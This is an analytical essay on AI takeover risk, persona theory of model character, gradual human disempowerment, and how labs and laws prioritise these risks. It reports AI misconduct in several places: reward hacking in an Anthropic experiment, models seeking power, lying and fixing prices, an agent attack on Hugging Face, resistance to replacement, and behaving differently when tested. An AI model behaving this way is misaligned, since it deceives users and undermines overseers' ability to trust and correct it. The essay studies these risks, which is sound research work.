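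Amodei still regards the danger as real. A model might copy the rebellious machines in science fiction, or take a moral idea to an extreme, such as deciding that humans deserve to die for eating animals. It might also be power-hungry simply because that is part of its character, just as some people enjoy the idea of being an evil mastermind more than they care about the mastermind's goals.

In one experiment, Anthropic told Claude not to cheat in its training exercises but used exercises where cheating was possible. After Claude cheated, it behaved as though it had concluded that it was a "bad person", and it became destructive in other ways. Anthropic solved the problem by telling Claude to cheat whenever it could, because this would help the researchers understand the exercises. Amodei stresses that the experiment used the company's real training exercises, so a developer could cause such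 a change without meaning to.

His main remedy is Claude's constitution, which describes the values and character Anthropic wants the model to have and explains the reasons for them. He expects this to generalise better than a long list of rules. He also wants researchers to examine the model's internal activity, since good behaviour in tests isn't enough to show that the model has the intended character.

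Yudkowsky replies, in a passage TheZvi quotes in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, that the number of goals makes no difference. A superintelligence that wanted paperclips, staples and giant clocks would be as dangerous as one that wanted only paperclips, because power would help it get all of them. Writers use a single goal because it makes the argument easier to explain. Yudkowsky and Soares's argument in their book also implies that a pleasant character is weak evidence of a system's underlying goals, because developers train for behaviour and don't choose the motives behind it.

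The point about the number of goals is fair, but Amodei had also questioned whether models pursue their goals in such a calculating way. TheZvi answers that they needn't, because a system guided by virtues or duties could also conclude that it should become more powerful to live up to them. He accepts that current models are psychologically complex, but sees this as a way of coping with limited ability. He expects the complexity to fade as systems become more capable, as he thinks it does when people become very good at something.

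The two sides differ most on whether a model's character persists as its ability grows, and there isn't much evidence about this. Some human experts do seem more single-minded within their field, but they don't usually lose their other values outside it. If character fades as ability grows, developers can learn little about a superintelligence from good results with today's models. If it persists, Yudkowsky and Soares have underestimated how well training can preserve a human-like character.

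### What more reinforcement learning could do

Reinforcement learning that rewards results can produce goal-directed behaviour without starting from a human character. DeepMind's systems learned to beat the best players at chess and Go without studying human games. Marks and colleagues therefore accept that a language model could also acquire goals that belong to no character.

Marks and colleagues have two reasons to doubt that this happens much at present. First, post-training may mostly bring out abilities the model already has. Second, a model that can already imitate people pursuing goals can meet most training targets by adapting that ability, much as evolution turned one kind of forelimb into wings and flippers. The evidence on the first reason is mixed. In one study, models struggled to learn unfamiliar codes for encrypting text, but in another, small models seemed to learn to solve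 hard chess puzzles from scratch. Marks and colleagues expect the first reason to weaken as companies do more reinforcement learning, but they had not noticed the theory becoming less useful during 2025, when companies greatly expanded post-training.

*I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety*, a forum post about artificial superintelligence (ASI), is more doubtful. It argues that models trained to reason through problems outperform a larger model, GPT-4.5, because they do something other than simulate a character. The post grants that Claude has kept a fairly similar character through such training, and that the persona theory has had some successes, since a little training in "harmlessness" seems to give a model a broad version of the human concept. But it questions whether that is a sound basis for making a superintelligence safe, or whether it even makes sense to ask what character one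 should have.

Reinforcement learning might also distort a character without replacing it. A commenter on *The persona selection model* drew on *AI 2027*, a scenario about how advanced AI might develop. In it, a company trains its model to be helpful, harmless and honest, then rewards it for finishing difficult tasks. The model's idea of honesty gradually loosens until it no longer counts convenient half-truths as lies. It starts gathering resources and flattering people to do its job well, but comes to do these things for their own sake. In the commenter's view, the original character would remain throughout, with no hidden one emerging, but by the end it would no longer resemble anyone in the text the model learned from.

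This would be hard to notice because, at every stage, the model could still truthfully describe itself as honest by its own standards. To detect it, developers would have to compare the model's behavior with what people ordinarily mean by honesty.

### Can an AI keep a human-like identity?

Another worry is that a human-like character may not suit an AI. A person has one body and one continuous life, so it is fairly clear what survival means for them. An AI system could regard itself as a single conversation, as the character in all its conversations, as the model's weights, or as a whole family of models. A system that identified with its weights might resist when the company replaced them, while one that identified with the family might see a new version as more like growing older than dying. Researchers have found that changing which of these identities a model is asked to adopt can affect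 its behaviour as much as changing its goal.

Models often adopt a human-like identity by default, even though it fits them badly. For example, a human negotiator remembers the last meeting, but a chatbot's user can often rewind the conversation and try again with a version that doesn't remember the first attempt. A model that thought through such differences might abandon the identity its developers relied on, and it is hard to know what it would adopt instead.

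Marks and colleagues want to add new role models to the training data, such as stories about AI systems that behave well, are comfortable with being switched off and don't mind having no lasting memory. They cite a 2026 study by Tice and colleagues, which found that adding pre-training text about AI behaving badly made the finished assistant behave worse, while adding text about AI behaving well made it behave better. This finding makes the published accounts of the campaign to save GPT-4o a little more worrying as training material, though they are a tiny part of a model's training data.

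The persona theory also suggests a problem with Suleyman's proposal that developers should stop AI from claiming to have feelings. If a model has learned to portray the Assistant as human-like, training it to deny feelings may teach it to portray an Assistant that has feelings and hides them. Marks and colleagues fear that this could make the character resentful or more willing to lie. They have not shown that it does, but developers could test it by training otherwise identical models to give different answers about their feelings, then comparing the models' honesty on other topics.

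### What the agents of 2026 suggest

In the AISI tests, Mythos 5 took actions that affected real people or organisations in some runs but not in others. Because the model had the same training in every run, neither ability alone nor a fixed character can explain the difference. The persona theory is consistent with it, since it allows the character to vary with the situation and with chance. But because the theory can explain both good and bad behaviour by the same model, its proponents need to specify in advance which situations will bring out each.

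Mythos 5's answers about whether an attack would harm real people were also a poor predictor of whether it would attack. Interviewing the Assistant is therefore not enough to establish what character an agent has after hours of work on a difficult task.

The agents that attacked Hugging Face don't fit the picture of a malicious character very well, since METR thought they joined in partly to help their peers. Developers usually want models to help others, but here that trait spread the damage. The agents' training had rewarded them for probing nearby systems. This may have taught them only a habit, or it may have made them more like a character who ignores rules, as cheating seems to have done in Anthropic's experiment. One of the researchers behind the persona theory has acknowledged that either kind of process could produce power-seeking or attempts to fool a test, and that nobody has good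 evidence to distinguish the two.

A human-like character can be ruthless. When testers asked Claude Opus 4.6 to maximise profits in a simulated business, it fixed prices with rival sellers and lied in negotiations, as some human managers would. Developers who keep AI recognisably human will still have to decide which humans it should resemble, and check that it continues to resemble them when its instructions reward different behaviour.

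### Character and capability together

Amodei thinks that millions of copies of an AI more able than any Nobel Prize winner would have a fairly good chance of taking over the world if they chose to, so for him the important question is whether they would. This suggests that the danger depends on both character and capability. A system's character may largely determine what it tries to do, and this matters more when the system is capable enough to achieve more of it.

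Suppose a company gives an AI agent a million tasks, and the agent attempts something seriously harmful in one of every 10,000. If 1 per cent of those 100 attempts succeed, there is one serious harm. The company then releases a more capable successor with a much better character. It makes only ten attempts in a million tasks, but half of them succeed, causing five serious harms. With the old character and the new abilities there would have been 50, so the better character prevented most of the harm, but the total still rose. If a single success could be an AI takeover, even ten attempts would be far too many.

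The example treats character and capability as separate, but they may not be. Training that makes an agent better at finishing tasks can also change its character. MacAskill and Davidson (2026), in *The importance of AI character*, count takeover among the outcomes an AI's character could affect, but developers can use character to influence the risk of takeover only if that character persists through the training.

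A more capable system's character may also be harder to judge. Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised during some of Anthropic's pre-release tests that it was being tested. A test model behaved worse when the company's researchers altered its internal activity so that it seemed to believe it was in ordinary use.

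## Could people lose control gradually, through the roles they hand to AI?

People might lose control even if AI had an excellent character, because they could come to prefer it to one another for almost every job. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes how humanity could lose its influence over the future without any AI system trying to take it. Companies, governments and individuals would hand AI one role after another because it was better or cheaper than a person, and each handover would leave people with a little less influence. Like a sudden takeover, this would require AI that outperforms people, but it would also require people to accept AI as a worker, an adviser or a companion.

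### What institutions need from people

Institutions serve people partly because people pressure them to, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. Kulveit and colleagues think institutions' dependence on people matters more, though it is less visible. Economies, cultures and states have always needed human work and thought, so they could not neglect people for long without breaking down.

In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of the economy, and about 60 per cent of national income goes to workers. Someone can buy a coffee because farmers, drivers and baristas work for wages, and she has money to spend because an employer wants her work. If AI did most of the work, households would earn less and firms would have less reason to make what households want. Firms would also let AI choose suppliers and investments, since a company that waited for human approval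 would lose business to one that didn't.

People could grow richer while losing control of the economy. Suppose an economy produces 100 units a year and people decide how to spend 90 of them. After decades of automation it produces 2,000, and people decide how to spend 200. They control more than twice as much spending as before, but their share has fallen from 90 to 10 per cent. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. It would become absolute if AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until people struggled to afford necessities. People might get little warning from their wages, which in a simple model that Kulveit and colleagues present rise during the early years of automation and collapse before machines can do every task.

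Culture has also depended on people to carry it, so a belief that ruined its followers tended to disappear with them. This limited how harmful a culture could become. That limit would weaken if AI systems wrote, recommended and eventually consumed much of what circulates. Kulveit and colleagues give the example of Sydney, a volatile persona that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, journalists wrote about it, and this text entered the training data of later models. Even Llama 3.1 405B, another company's model, would take on a similar character after a few lines of prompting. Sydney did little harm, but it shows how a cultural pattern can last because AI models reproduce it easily.

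Governments need citizens to pay taxes, staff their offices and serve in the police and army. Governments funded by oil revenue can more easily ignore their citizens, and Kulveit and colleagues expect the same of governments funded by taxes from AI companies. Human soldiers and police can also refuse orders, which restrains even dictators. A government with automated forces would have less to fear from mutiny or revolution.

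Kulveit and colleagues think that having the state repair a broken economy, for instance by taxing AI profits and paying everyone an income, would only move the problem from the economy to the state, because citizens would depend on the state for their living just as it stopped depending on them for revenue. Regulating AI-made culture would likewise give officials more control over what people read. Companies could spend what they earn from automation on lobbying for more of it. People with AI partners have a personal reason to fight the stigma against such relationships, and weaker stigma would make it easier for others to start them.

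These connections could also help keep all three systems healthy, as they sometimes do now. Kulveit and colleagues accept that the connections themselves favour neither outcome. They are pessimistic because they also think competition pushes companies, states and individuals towards using fewer people.

### How a ministry could lose its advisers

Suppose a housing ministry employs 40 policy analysts and gives them an AI model to summarise reports. The model does this well, and within a year it is drafting policy options. The minister likes it because it is patient and remembers their earlier conversations. Its advice is usually right, so she and her staff check it less. The finance ministry notices that the analysts mostly approve drafts, and stops funding replacements for those who leave.

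Kulveit and colleagues similarly imagine politicians who ask AI which laws to pass, how to write them and what the existing law is. David Duvenaud, a co-author, told Rob Wiblin in an interview recorded in August 2025 that politicians would gradually become "passthroughs" for AI. He expects voters to benefit at first, since good politicians already rely on advisers and could be more effective with AI.

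The ministry's decline depends on capability at some steps and on acceptance at others:

| Step | Does it need capable AI? | Does it need people's acceptance? |
|---|---|---|
| The AI drafts advice as well as an analyst | Yes | Only enough to let staff try it |
| The minister and her staff stop checking | It has to be right most of the time | Yes, mainly trust |
| The ministry stops hiring analysts | Not yet, if managers expect AI to do the job soon | Yes, from whoever controls the budget |
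| The remaining analysts lose their bargaining power | Yes, the ministry must be able to manage without them | Not from the analysts, who may object |
| Going back becomes expensive | No further progress is necessary | Habit contributes, but so do lost skills and pressure from rival governments |

The third step can come before the AI is ready. Kulveit and colleagues point out that firms and individuals have less reason to invest in a skill once they expect machines to take it over, and the resulting shortage of skilled people makes automation more necessary.

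Going back could take a long time. Suppose the ministry had 40 analysts, and each year four left and four were hired. After five years without hiring, it has 20. If a new minister hires eight a year while four still leave, getting back to 40 takes five years. If an analyst takes six years to learn the job, the team won't be fully trained until about 11 years after she starts hiring, which is longer than most ministers stay in office.

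That would be a serious loss, but people could still reverse it. Sienicki and Sienicki count people as permanently disempowered only if they have lost their influence over important decisions and have no realistic way to get it back, so dependence on AI is not enough. By contrast, *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) argues that delegation wears away human skill, that people without the skill can't challenge AI's decisions, and that the loss then becomes irreversible. In the housing ministry, the loss would be irreversible only if nobody could train new analysts, or if nobody with the authority to hire them wanted to.

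The minister might not feel that she had lost anything. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) describes Bales's distinction between AI that exercises power over people, AI that leaves them less able to get what they want, and AI that plays the key role in deciding humanity's future. Bales calls the last kind disenfranchisement, and the housing ministry is a small example of it. The minister gets most of what she asks for, but the AI increasingly shapes what she asks for. Even if Farrell and Shalizi are right that no machine can make a ministry's political compromises for it, she would still be choosing from options that the AI had selected and described.

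People could gradually lose control even if they keep their jobs. Sharma and colleagues expect people working alone to face competition from people working with AI before they face it from AI alone. If these mixed teams outcompete people working alone because they are faster, but their work reflects human values less well, important work could drift away from what people want.

When METR investigated the Hugging Face attack, it had to leave most of the transcripts for AI agents to review, although it rated their judgement below that of human researchers. Kulveit and colleagues had predicted that reviewing AI decisions might require more AI. The case also suggests that trust is less necessary than the ministry example implies, since people may give a task to an AI they distrust when they have too much work to do themselves.

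### Many small harms and one collapse

In Kulveit and colleagues' account, society may run smoothly while people lose their influence over it. Kasirzadeh's *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) instead describes a slow route to collapse. She calls a risk *decisive* if it comes from an abrupt, large-scale event, such as a superintelligence taking over, and *accumulative* if smaller harms weaken society over time until a further shock causes an irreversible collapse. She compares accumulative risk to greenhouse gas emissions, which seem minor individually but together can change the climate.

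Her example is set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025. AI assistants manipulate people, adapting to each person's responses, and fabricated evidence is so common that rational public debate is almost impossible. Governments watch their citizens constantly, and citizens censor themselves. Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents. Already unstable financial markets crash, and years of disinformation make it harder to restore order. Faults in the AI systems that run hospitals and communications add to the damage, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

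Manipulation and lost trust make this society fragile, and a technically skilled attack causes its collapse, so the scenario combines the dangers of social interaction with AI and of raw capability. It doesn't require superintelligence, or even one system responsible for most of the harm.

The weak point in Kasirzadeh's argument is the claim that society could not recover. To the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity's prospects, she replies that the world is now far more interconnected, and cites how COVID-19 disrupted economies and supply chains everywhere. That is a good reason to expect a crisis to spread, but it doesn't show that the damage would be permanent. Most economies recovered from the pandemic within a few years. Her scenario would be much worse, but she still needs a separate argument for why survivors could not rebuild over decades or centuries.

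### Would people let it happen?

People in these scenarios put up surprisingly little resistance. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) argues that both accounts include feedback that makes matters worse but leave out feedback that would slow the process. Jedlička thinks people who lose their jobs or independence are likely to organise, and that the resulting conflict could change the outcome.

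He cites the Luddites, English textile workers who broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers who attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. His recent examples include hunger strikes against AI development, attempts to sabotage models by corrupting their training data, and the 2023 strike by Hollywood writers, who won limits on how studios could use AI. Many workers now under threat are highly skilled professionals, who may be better placed to organise than the Luddites were.

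Jedlička also expects close contact with AI to divide people. Some will become attached to it and defend it, while others will feel that it limits their freedom and push back, which psychologists call *reactance*. He imagines politics splitting between "AI-loyalists", whose livelihoods may also depend on the industry, and "anti-AI radicals". The campaign to save GPT-4o was a small example of loyalists organising, so a mobilised public will not necessarily slow the handover of roles to AI.

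Expectations can change events too. If enough customers believe a bank will fail and withdraw their money, it fails. Similarly, people who believe that superintelligence is coming may act on that belief long before it arrives, if it ever does. Jedlička calls this reaction a *social singularity* when it becomes strong enough to change how AI is developed, used or governed. The term adapts "technological singularity", a hypothetical point after which people can no longer control or predict AI progress. A forecast of disempowerment could therefore prove false because people believed it and acted in time.

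He is a little unfair to the accounts he criticises. Kasirzadeh allows for temporary recoveries on the way to collapse, and Kulveit and colleagues discuss protest and revolution, though mainly to explain why AI-equipped police could defeat them. His own idea is hard to test because he doesn't say how much protest or regulation would amount to a social singularity, so people may recognise one only afterwards. He offers the idea as a way to imagine more possible futures, not as a prediction, and concedes that current protests are too small to stop the spread of AI.

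The historical examples suggest that resistance is likely to work best early on. The Hollywood writers had leverage because the studios still needed their scripts. A strike by the housing ministry's analysts would hurt in the first year, but might go almost unnoticed once the ministry had learned to manage without them. The early period is also when the harm is hardest to see and many people are enjoying cheaper services.

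Late resistance could even make matters worse. Duvenaud imagines a country where 30 or 40 per cent of people have no work, plenty of time to protest and AI to help them. He thinks the state would restrict their freedom in order to keep functioning, and could do so because it no longer needed them to move about freely and go to work. He also doubts that elections would help much. Politicians would promise to protect human jobs, but competition with other countries would leave them few ways to do it.

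Jedlička does not expect all countries to follow the same path. He thinks the European Union's worker protections may soften the shock, while the Chinese government tightly controls how companies use AI. These differences weaken the prediction of a single worldwide decline. Kulveit and colleagues argue, however, that if some countries hold back to protect human influence, the most powerful economies may end up being those where people have the least influence.

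### Would aligned AI prevent it?

Another critic thinks people who fear gradual disempowerment worry too much about AI and too little about other people. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on the paper, the critic accepts that wages could disappear but argues that people would still own the companies and machines. The income would go to those owners, and governments could tax anything the AI systems earned. The likely result would be a few extremely powerful people. The critic sees no convincing reason why they would lose power too if AI reliably did what its operators wanted. Truthful AI assistants would warn them before it happened, and only a few dozen leaders of governments and companies would have to agree on how to prevent it. The critic guesses that the disempowerment of everyone, with alignment solved, is about a tenth as likely as either an extreme concentration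 of human power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

That is a strong objection to the claim that everyone would lose control, but people outside the few dozen could still lose it. Duvenaud answers that ownership can be a poor predictor of who ends up with power. Before the Industrial Revolution, English aristocrats owned the land and had the political connections, yet most of the wealth it created went to others. Kings who once held absolute power became figureheads.

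The comparison with kings supports Duvenaud's argument less than it seems to. Charles I of England and Louis XVI of France were overthrown and beheaded, and later monarchs knew what could happen if they refused to give up power. If AI systems also had to win power by force, the result would be closer to an ordinary takeover than to a gradual loss of control. Duvenaud admits he has no "slam-dunk story" for how people would end up without even a small, permanent share of the wealth.

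The point about truthful assistants depends on whom the AI serves. If the housing ministry's AI served the minister personally, it could give her powers that officials and courts now restrain. If it served the ministry as an institution, it might keep producing housing policy regardless of what she wanted. Kulveit and colleagues argue that society can drift away from human interests even if each AI system does what its operator asks.

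The critic also questions whether handing over decisions would be bad, because people are often selfish and mistaken, and well-aligned AI might govern more wisely and give them more of what they want. Duvenaud would rather humans kept the power to decide, since they could still choose an AI-run future later. People who hand over a decision by mistake may not be able to take it back.

The critic then tried to construct the best case for gradual disempowerment and found it more convincing than expected. In this scenario, companies compete to sell AI that doesn't seek power but isn't fully truthful. It flatters users and plays down distant dangers because customers prefer this. People come to believe that AI has a right to pursue its own projects, and they take warnings as attacks on their status. Fewer and fewer people want truthful AI, though it is still available.

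This scenario depends heavily on how people feel about AI. The early steps are plausible, since the sycophancy experiments and Claude users' ratings both suggest that people tend to approve of an AI that agrees with them. A minister who replaces an honest AI adviser with a more agreeable one will no longer hear the honest one's warnings. The later steps are far more speculative, since nobody has shown that people would keep preferring agreeable AI once they could see the damage.

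The critic would leave most of this problem for later, because a slow decline gives people time to notice and respond with AI's help. That would be sensible if people noticed while they still had the skills and bargaining power to act. Rising incomes could hide the decline for years, so Kulveit and colleagues want governments and researchers to start measuring it now, for example by tracking how many major corporate decisions AI makes and how much widely read material people still write.

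Duvenaud puts the chance that much of what humanity values will be destroyed by 2100 at 70 to 80 per cent. He thinks the most likely path is that people hand over some of their roles and then quickly lose control of a more powerful system, before the gradual process has run its full course. Gradual disempowerment would then make a sudden takeover harder to stop, because a society that had let its analysts, inspectors and engineers go would have fewer people able to notice it and intervene.

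## Which risks get attention under each framing?

AI companies choose which dangers to test their models for before release. They assign staff and computing time to those tests, and in some cases the results can hold back a product. Persuasion matters under both framings, but OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic have each treated it differently.

### What the companies test for

In December 2023 OpenAI published a trial version of its Preparedness Framework, which listed four dangers it would check new models for: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion, and a model's ability to act on its own. When OpenAI rated GPT-4o the following August, the model scored above "low" only on persuasion, and only narrowly.

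The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) dropped persuasion from the risks it tracks. It tracks biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. A risk must meet five criteria to be tracked. There must be a plausible route to harm and a way to measure the capability behind it. The harm must be severe, which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It must also have been impossible without advanced AI. Finally, the harm must either be immediate or have no feasible remedy.

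OpenAI says persuasion does not fit these criteria, but not which ones it fails. Persuasiveness seems measurable, since Hackenburg and colleagues have compared it across many models, though a shift on a survey scale falls far short of severe harm. The last criterion looks harder to meet. If a chatbot slowly changed whom millions of people confided in or voted for, the damage would not be immediate, and people who study gradual disempowerment disagree about whether a society could repair it. A list with this criterion will tend to omit slow harms, even large ones.

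One kind of persuasion stayed in the framework. OpenAI promised to research whether models could carry out long attacks without human direction, including by tricking people into giving them access. Talking an employee into revealing a password would be an example, and it is close to how Bostrom thought about social manipulation.

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) handles influence over the public outside its tracked areas, through the Model Spec (the company's public rules for how its models should behave), limits on political campaigning, and investigations of misuse. Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe, a research institute, told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a problem for society and regulators. That is partly reasonable, because OpenAI can't repair a country's politics. But the framework bars OpenAI from releasing a model with "high" capability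 in a tracked area until it has adequate safeguards. Limits on campaigning restrict customers, but they don't set a level of persuasiveness at which OpenAI should hold back a model.

The ban also does not address influence that no customer intended. For example, ten days after publishing the new framework, OpenAI released the flattering version of GPT-4o that it soon had to withdraw.

In October 2025 OpenAI added emotional reliance to the standard safety tests for future models. The test checks for answers that OpenAI prohibits because they encourage unhealthy dependence. On deliberately difficult conversations, the updated GPT-5 gave acceptable answers 97 per cent of the time, up from 50 per cent. In the company's wider mental health reviews, clinicians agreed on only 71 to 77 per cent of ratings, so even specialists differ over what a good answer is. None of the company's mental health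 scores measure how users fared, and OpenAI's announcement did not set a minimum score for release.

Legal requirements have since put manipulation back on one of OpenAI's lists. The company's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how it complies with Californian and European rules, covers harmful manipulation alongside cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control. The framework sets out three levels of capability for each of the other dangers but none for manipulation, where OpenAI calls its approach "exploratory". OpenAI argues that monitoring a model after release is often a better way to deal with influence operations than testing it beforehand. That makes some sense, because a propaganda campaign depends on fake accounts and a real audience, which a laboratory test can't reproduce. But monitoring finds a problem only after people have been exposed to it. OpenAI also describes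 most of its levels for loss of control as exploratory, so uncertainty alone didn't have to stop it from drafting some for manipulation.

Google DeepMind (2025) added manipulation to its framework five months after OpenAI dropped persuasion. Its threshold covers models that someone could misuse to substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, likely causing severe harm. The definition refers to change over a user's interactions with the model, so it could cover influence that builds up. But it requires misuse, which would exclude a likeable persona that gained influence without anyone planning it.

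In the October 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, since rewritten, Anthropic gave a third reason for leaving persuasion out of its commitments. It recognised the risks of highly persuasive models but thought the capability was not yet understood well enough to include. Claude's constitution, published in January 2026, instead treats the problem as one of character. It tells Claude to influence people's beliefs only by legitimate means, such as evidence and sound argument, and to avoid encouraging reliance that a person would not endorse on reflection.

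OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework. The changes reported in The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* concern monitoring, security and alignment during training. OpenAI was still using its April 2025 criteria in September, when *Path to Astra* identified GPT-6 Astra as the company's first model with "critical" hacking ability. In late October, OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values, including care and human agency, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*. Under the new version, models should help users make their own decisions, though OpenAI admitted that its current models don't fully meet the guidelines. OpenAI can therefore stop a release because of a model's hacking ability, but it addresses a model's influence over users mostly through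 how it trains the model to behave.

### What the laws count as harm

Lawmakers have made a similar distinction between AI that people might treat as a companion and AI that is exceptionally capable. In autumn 2025, California passed SB 243, which covers companion chatbots, and SB 53, which covers frontier models, the most advanced models at a given time. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois's SB 315 also cover frontier models.

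China's internet regulator published draft rules on human-like AI services in December 2025, and rules have been in force since July 2026. The draft gives a good idea of what worried officials. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission, which protects consumers, opened an inquiry into companion chatbots in September 2025. It ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and the maker of Character.AI, to provide information, but did not accuse them of breaking the law.

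| Measure | What triggers a duty | Main harms it names | Who must act, and how |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 243 | Offering a chatbot that can meet social needs and sustain a relationship | Suicide and self-harm, mistaking the chatbot for a person, sexual material shown to minors | Operators must disclose that it is AI where users could be misled, have a plan for suicidal users, and remind known minors to take breaks |
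| China's December 2025 draft | Offering AI that imitates a human personality and engages users emotionally | Dependence, emotional manipulation, self-harm | Providers must remind users to pause after two hours and have a person step in during a crisis |
| The FTC's 2025 inquiry | Receiving an order from the FTC | Harm to children and teenagers | Seven companies must explain how they test for harm and make money from engagement |
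| California's SB 53 | Training a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations, with extra duties for companies above $500 million in annual revenue | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from one incident | Large developers must publish a safety framework, and developers must report serious incidents to the state |

SB 53 sets a much lower bar for harm than OpenAI's own framework, which requires thousands of casualties, but the harm must come from "one incident". In the earlier invented example, heavy chatbot use caused about 2,160 extra first episodes of psychosis a year. That is more than 40 times the law's figure of 50, yet the law would not add the episodes together, because they would occur one at a time in thousands of homes. SB 53 also covers only certain kinds of incident, such as help with weapons, serious crimes by an unsupervised model, and a model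 evading its developer's control.

SB 243 has the opposite gap. It would not have applied to the attack on Hugging Face, because the agents weren't offering anyone companionship and the model behind most of the attack had no public users. A person harmed by a violation of SB 243 can sue the operator, but only California's attorney general can seek SB 53's penalties. This difference fits the harms each law addresses, since there is usually an identifiable victim when a companion chatbot causes harm but none when a catastrophe is averted.

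The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models covers both concerns, listing harmful manipulation and loss of control among four risks that developers of the most advanced models should assess. Its definition of manipulation includes influence over important decision-makers as well as large populations. OpenAI's definition mentions election interference and campaigns to manipulate public opinion but leaves out decision-makers. The omission matters because a takeover might depend on persuading only a few such people.

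American federal policy has moved against state regulation of AI. In a November 2026 report, TVW, a public affairs broadcaster in Washington state, described presidential orders limiting state AI rules and a voluntary arrangement in which intelligence agencies examine frontier models before release. One order, from December 2025, asked for draft legislation to override state AI laws but exempted laws on child safety. State laws on AI companions may therefore survive more easily than those on frontier models, at least where they protect children. The voluntary examinations give more attention to capability risks, since intelligence agencies seem more likely to look for hacking and weapons expertise than for flattery.

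### Does one worry crowd out the other?

A columnist for ITWeb, a South African technology site, argues that fear of superintelligence could divert attention from insecure products, surveillance and data centres' use of water and electricity. The columnist adds that saying an AI has "gone rogue" hides the role of the people who gave it access and failed to supervise it.

In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) set out this distraction argument in steps. The first premise is that talk of extinction increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates, helps companies steer discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to write laws about future AI. The second is that these effects draw attention away from present harms. For each effect, Swoboda and colleagues ask whether it exists, whether talk of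 extinction causes it, and whether it distracts people from those harms.

They find little support for the argument. Investment in generative AI grew almost eightfold in 2023, to $25.2 billion, but ChatGPT's success is a simpler explanation for both the investment and the fear. Executives have dominated policy in other industries too, and tobacco and energy companies generally did so by downplaying dangers. In 2024 Gavin Newsom, California's governor, vetoed a bill on catastrophic AI risk while signing several on current problems such as deepfakes.

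One author works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extreme risks from AI, so the paper's conclusion is worth checking against later events. In 2025 Newsom signed SB 53, on frontier models, and SB 243, on companion chatbots, two weeks apart. He also vetoed a stricter bill on chatbots for minors, but his stated reason was that it might stop minors from using such tools altogether. Concern about frontier models doesn't seem to have made California less willing to regulate companion chatbots, though it may have had that effect in legislatures with less time or fewer staff.

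Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich tested whether warnings about AI catastrophe distract people from AI's immediate harms. In three experiments published in 2025, they showed 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat, described its immediate harms, or emphasised its benefits. Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms. Participants were much more concerned about immediate harms than about catastrophe, whichever headlines they had read.

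That is good evidence against the simplest version of the distraction argument. But participants read a few headlines, not years of news coverage, and they could say they were very worried about everything. A review, *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), notes that the result doesn't show what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential policy agendas can make documented harms less visible. The result and their argument could both be true, since a reader can worry about two risks while a government committee holds hearings on only one.

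Polls also suggest that the public can worry about both kinds of risk at once. In a Pew Research Center survey from June 2025, half of American adults expected AI to make people worse at forming meaningful relationships, while 5 per cent expected it to help. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that August, 71 per cent worried that AI would put too many people out of work permanently, and about two-thirds worried that people would abandon human relationships for AI companions. In YouGov polling that year, roughly four in ten were concerned about AI ending the human race. The questions differed, so the percentages are only roughly comparable. They also predate the attacks and warnings of summer 2026, and fear of extinction may well have grown since then.

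Experts don't agree on one main danger. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 specialists which three of 24 risks concerned them most over the years to 2030. Weapons and cyberattacks were the most popular choice, picked by 26.8 per cent of them, compared with the 12.5 per cent expected if everyone had chosen at random. Centralised power came second and disinformation third, and the loss of a shared sense of reality tied with dangerous capabilities for fourth. The top five include concerns from both framings.

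Summaries of expert opinion can also make experts' fears sound more specific than they are. Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute told TVW that the typical AI researcher in a survey by the research group AI Impacts saw about a 10 per cent chance that AI "kills us all". In the 2023 survey, that figure was the median answer to a question that also counted permanent and severe disempowerment, and the medians for two similar questions were 5 per cent. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), one expert said the top misconception about catastrophic risk was that it "stems from rogue AI, and not slow structural harms to society that accumulate". Someone who thinks this can give a high probability of catastrophe and still agree with much of the social framing.

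Unlike worry, money and working hours spent on one problem can't be spent on another. Swoboda and colleagues accept that there may be some trade-offs of this kind. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI said it was giving more computing power to studying how its systems reason and act. That leaves less for other work, though the research could also help with personas, since similar methods have found character traits inside models. Companies publish little about how they divide safety staff between work on attacks and work on people's relationships with AI, so outsiders can't tell whether one is displacing the other.

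### Could ordinary precautions be enough?

Swoboda and colleagues also examine the "argument from human frailty". Its premise is that AI could threaten humanity's existence only in combination with human weaknesses, such as carelessness, greed or believing the hype. Reducing those weaknesses would then reduce the danger, and there are plenty of other reasons to reduce them, so the conclusion is that research into superintelligence and takeover needs little extra money.

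The incidents of 2026 give this some support. The testers at AISI had left internet access on, and OpenAI was slow to notice what its agents were doing. Better supervision might have prevented much of the trouble, and it would not have required a theory of superintelligence.

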